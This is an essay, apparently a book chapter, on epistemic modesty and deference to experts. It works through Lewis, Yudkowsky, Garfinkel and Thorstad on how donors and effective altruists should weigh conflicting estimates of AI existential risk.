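Lewis defends a strong form of epistemic modesty, in which you give your own reading of the arguments no more weight than that of any other equally capable person. He imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. After they discuss one tree at length, Adam is 80 per cent sure that it is an oak and Beatrice is 40 per cent sure. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees but knows that the two are equally reliable, should say 60 per cent. Over thousands of such trees, Oliver would be more accurate if he split the difference than if he always sided with Adam.

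Lewis thinks Adam should say 60 per cent, as Oliver does, because Adam knows everything Oliver knows about how reliable he and Beatrice are. Beatrice thinks her reasons are better, just as Adam may think his are. Adam's reasons are also what led him to 80 per cent, so giving them extra weight would count them twice. If Beatrice were an expert, Adam should move further towards her view. Lewis compares the layperson to a sundial and the expert to an atomic clock, since the sundial adds almost no information once you have read the clock.

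The best objection to modesty is that you must first decide who the experts are. Lewis raises it himself with an example from the early 1940s. Specialists in explosives would probably have denied that anyone could soon build a bomb vastly more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was possible. To know whom to ask, you had to see that the question was about physics. Choosing the experts therefore requires the personal judgement that modesty was supposed to exclude.

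Lewis doesn't apply his method to AI risk in the essay, and doing so is difficult because the result depends on whose estimates are included. A donor who gives equal weight to the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, the AI researchers' 5 per cent and the safety leaders' 25 per cent gets an average of about 10 per cent. If she leaves out the safety leaders because they chose their careers out of worry, the average falls below 3 per cent. The three groups also answered slightly different questions, so she would have to judge how much that matters.

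In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a doctoral student researching these risks tried to estimate them by deferring to experts. The student couldn't decide whether the experts were AI-safety researchers, who were worried before they started, or AI researchers in general, who often hadn't considered the arguments. The resulting estimates were a 5 to 95 per cent chance that human-level AI would arrive in 10 to 40 years, and a 0.1 to 95 per cent chance that it would then cause a permanent catastrophe. Multiplying the lowest figures together gives 1 in 20,000, and multiplying the highest gives 90 per cent, a range too wide to help a donor choose between AI safety and mosquito nets.

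Lewis makes two suggestions that help a little. The first is to see which way people's views move when rival groups of experts talk to each other. On AI the results are mixed, since Bengio became more worried but the superforecasters hardly moved after four months of discussion. The second is that anyone with a powerful new argument should publish it and see how far the experts shift. Bostrom did this with a book in 2014. Russell agreed with him and others heard him out respectfully, but two years later only 5 per cent of machine-learning researchers ranked the problem among the most important in their field. By Lewis's standard, a donor who had found the book's argument overwhelming should have become much less sure of it, without dismissing it.

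### Yudkowsky's argument against it

Yudkowsky first asks whether anyone had a reason to get the answer right. He wouldn't try to out-guess the market on Microsoft's share price, because anyone who finds a mistake in it can get rich by correcting it. For the same reason, a $20 bill that seems to have been lying on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours is probably fake or glued down. But the governors of Japan's central bank got no bonus when the economy grew, and no outsider could profit by correcting their policy. He was therefore willing to believe economics bloggers who said that the bank was creating too little money.

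He reasoned the same way about his wife's severe winter depression, which a standard light box hadn't helped. He found no studies of much brighter light, but he didn't assume doctors had a good reason for not trying it. He spent about $600 on the experiment and put up 130 bulbs, and her symptoms mostly went away that winter.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found this persuasive within limits. In his *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he writes that incentives can stop an institution from adopting sensible policies even when many of its own experts know better, and that it can make sense to defy the institution in such cases.

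Applied to AI, the theory explains why academics might have neglected the problem of giving machines safe goals even if there was useful work to do. They had to publish in established fields, and hardly anyone would have rewarded them for starting a new one. This is a good reason not to treat the neglect before 2015 as proof that the work was pointless. But explaining the neglect does little to show whether AI is dangerous, so a donor would still have to judge the danger from the arguments.

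Explanations of this kind are also too easy to find, because nearly every profession has bad incentives somewhere, and so do its critics. MIRI was free of the pressure to publish in journals, but it also had no referees who might have caught its mistakes, and Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that it lacked feedback. Lewis doubts that anyone can reliably tell when to disagree with experts. In his experience, the best contrarians are right more often than chance would predict but still wrong more often than not.

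Yudkowsky's main example is weaker than it looks. He relied on economists who had made good predictions, and a commenter under the chapter noticed that a modest person could have reached the same view by comparing the experts' records. The view itself is also disputed. Another commenter pointed out that Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 1.4 per cent a year between 1992 and 2007, not far below America's 2 per cent. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* argues that Yudkowsky made a mistake about Japan that undermines a key point of the book.

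In practice, Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree less than this suggests. Yudkowsky ends his book, in *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, by calling both modesty and immodesty "bad heuristics", because people who try to correct for one overshoot into the other. Lewis wants some people to keep investigating ideas that experts reject. They mainly disagree about how often experts fail and whether an outsider can tell when they do.

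### Independent impressions

Lewis proposes that people keep track of two probabilities. An independent impression is what you would believe from the arguments alone, and an all-things-considered belief also accounts for what other people think. Adam's impression that the tree is an oak stays at 80 per cent, while his belief is 60 per cent. A comment under *In defence of epistemic modesty* traces the terms "impressions" and "beliefs" to a 2008 discussion started by Hal Finney, and credits Katja Grace with reviving them in 2017.

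Scott Sumner, the economist worried by the rival lists of AI experts, does something similar in his own field. He argues publicly for his theories about monetary policy, but says that a dictator who shared his views should carry out the policy most economists favour.

People who report only their beliefs can mislead others. Suppose Adam's figure is 80 per cent, and Beatrice has moved from her own impression of 40 per cent to 60 out of respect for him. She tells Charlie only the 60. Charlie, whose own impression is 40 per cent, averages the three figures and gets 60 per cent, unknowingly counting Adam's opinion one and a half times. If Beatrice had told him her impression instead, he would have got about 53 per cent.

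The problem gets worse in larger groups. Suppose people speak in turn, and everyone after the first speaker gives a weighted average of a personal impression and the average of all earlier answers. The table shows how much of the group's final average comes from the first speaker:

| Weight on earlier answers | First speaker's share among 10 people | Among 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
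| 50% | 35% | 11% |
| 80% | 67% | 43% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If 100 people answer in turn and each gives 80 per cent weight to the average of the earlier answers, the first person's impression makes up 43 per cent of the group's average. If everyone defers completely, the group's answer reflects only what the first person knew, and nobody will discover if that person was wrong. Each person may have a good reason to defer, since the average of several opinions is usually better than one. The group could get this benefit without losing independent information if everyone stated their own impressions before averaging them.

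### Deferring to each other

Effective altruists who rejected outside authority often deferred to one another instead. Lewis complained in 2017 that the movement's agreement with a few "thought leaders" came close to "fawning obeisance". He thought this combined the faults of deference and independent reasoning, because members dismissed outside experts too readily and then united behind one eccentric and overconfident view from within the movement.

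Some members of the movement have described deferring to other people's opinions. A student who had helped to run a training programme for AI-safety researchers admitted to copying a small Berkeley circle's opinions about which research was promising. The student also suspected that everyone, up to the staff of Open Philanthropy, thought somebody else had checked the movement's biggest assumptions. Another member often asked people who worked on AI risk, or were interested in it, why they thought it was so important, and one of the first reasons they gave was that many smart people were worried. These anecdotes don't show how common such deference was.

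It is reasonable to believe something because clever people do, as long as they didn't all get it from one another. Members of a movement can sometimes tell whether they did, because they know how its beliefs developed. Some effective altruists have therefore suggested giving extra weight to the movement's unusual beliefs if members began with ordinary opinions and changed them after doing research. They would give no extra weight to unusual beliefs that members held from the start, and would move back towards what outsiders think.

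Some effective altruists became concerned about AI risk through enquiry, while others were already interested in it when they joined. Karnofsky began as a sceptic and changed his mind after years of enquiry, so his belief is informative. But Thorstad traces some of the interest to transhumanism, a movement that hoped to transform humanity through technology and that influenced Bostrom. People from that background were thinking about superhuman machines before effective altruism existed, so their agreement that such machines matter reflects who joined it more than what anyone found out.

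### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, which frightened some newer effective altruists. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that they shouldn't defer to him more than to any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel also took the danger seriously, and estimated the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at somewhere in the low to middle single digits, as a percentage.

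His case rested on Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. At about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement finding a deep insight and using little computing power to build an AI that could rewrite its own code. Progress has instead depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. Yudkowsky has also underestimated progress on certain measures, and reports losing money to a friend who bet that AI would improve faster on them than Yudkowsky expected.

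Garfinkel admitted that he had picked out Yudkowsky's bad predictions, and he thought there was about an even chance that he would later want to correct something in the essay. His list shows that Yudkowsky had been very confident about dramatic predictions before and been wrong, which is a reason to be wary when Yudkowsky is almost certain of another, but a list chosen this way can't show how often he is right.

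An AI-safety researcher replied in the comments that a mixed record comes with breaking new ground, and that many people with cleaner records had never made a big claim early enough to be wrong. The researcher thought Yudkowsky had earned more trust than almost anyone about which ideas to take seriously, although he was probably overconfident about the probabilities. Someone can be excellent at noticing neglected problems and poor at estimating how likely they are. The researcher also counted it in Yudkowsky's favour that effective altruists had moved strongly towards his views over the previous decade. That is much weaker evidence, because if they moved by deferring to him, their agreement isn't independent support for his views.

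Another commenter explained why the exact probability matters. If AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone, preventing a pandemic from causing extinction is worth only a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be, because AI would almost certainly kill everyone anyway. If the chance is below 50 per cent, the pandemic work keeps more than half its value. A donor who adopted Yudkowsky's certainty might therefore abandon work that most other people worried about AI would want her to fund.

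Adopting one of a person's estimates without the rest of their views can also cause mistakes. The AI-safety researcher argued that people should defer to a whole, coherent outlook. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent but thinks a research programme would remove only 1/100,000 of that risk. A moderate puts the chance at 5 per cent and thinks the programme would remove 1/1,000 of it. The programme's chance of averting a catastrophe is then about 1 in 100,000 on the pessimist's view and 1 in 20,000 on the moderate's. A donor who trusts them equally should average those two results, which gives about 1 in 33,000. If she instead multiplies their average probability of catastrophe by the average fraction removed, she gets about 1 in 3,800. That makes the programme look nearly nine times as effective, and more effective than either adviser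 thinks it is.

After the discussion, Garfinkel posted that if he rewrote the essay, he would either leave out its general conclusion about deferring to Yudkowsky or argue for it more fully.

Insiders can also earn trust in ways other than forecasting. Karnofsky came to respect Shulman after seeing how critically he read evidence. Yudkowsky once thought that Bostrom would get nothing done in academia, but became slower to disagree with him after watching him found a research institute. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had each watched the other person's work closely for a long time, so they had much more evidence than a new member who had only heard that Shulman or Bostrom was brilliant.

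### Scrutiny from academics

Thorstad writes a blog that uses academic research to criticise and try to improve effective altruism. He knows the arguments well because he spent three years at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which has ties to the movement, and his contract required him to spend half his time on longtermism. He thinks that existential risk is not very high and that the case for working on it often depends on speculation, such as the idea that the danger will fall by many orders of magnitude and stay low if humanity survives the next few generations.

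Hiring people like Thorstad partly remedies the shortage of full-time sceptics that bothered Nuño Sempere, because a philosopher with a salary and no duty to agree has time to write a careful rebuttal. But Thorstad also complains that a massive influx of philanthropic money has pulled academic work on AI towards existential risk. Academics who depend on that money may not be much more independent than the movement's own staff. Pierson and Gibert, who kept editorial control, disclose that a grant from effective altruists helped to start the podcast on which Thorstad made this complaint.

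Thorstad and Nate Soares both knew the literature, yet they gave the lowest and highest estimates, respectively, of all Carlsmith's reviewers. A donor who wanted to defer to someone who had studied the question would have found no consensus to adopt and would still have had to read both reviewers' reasons.
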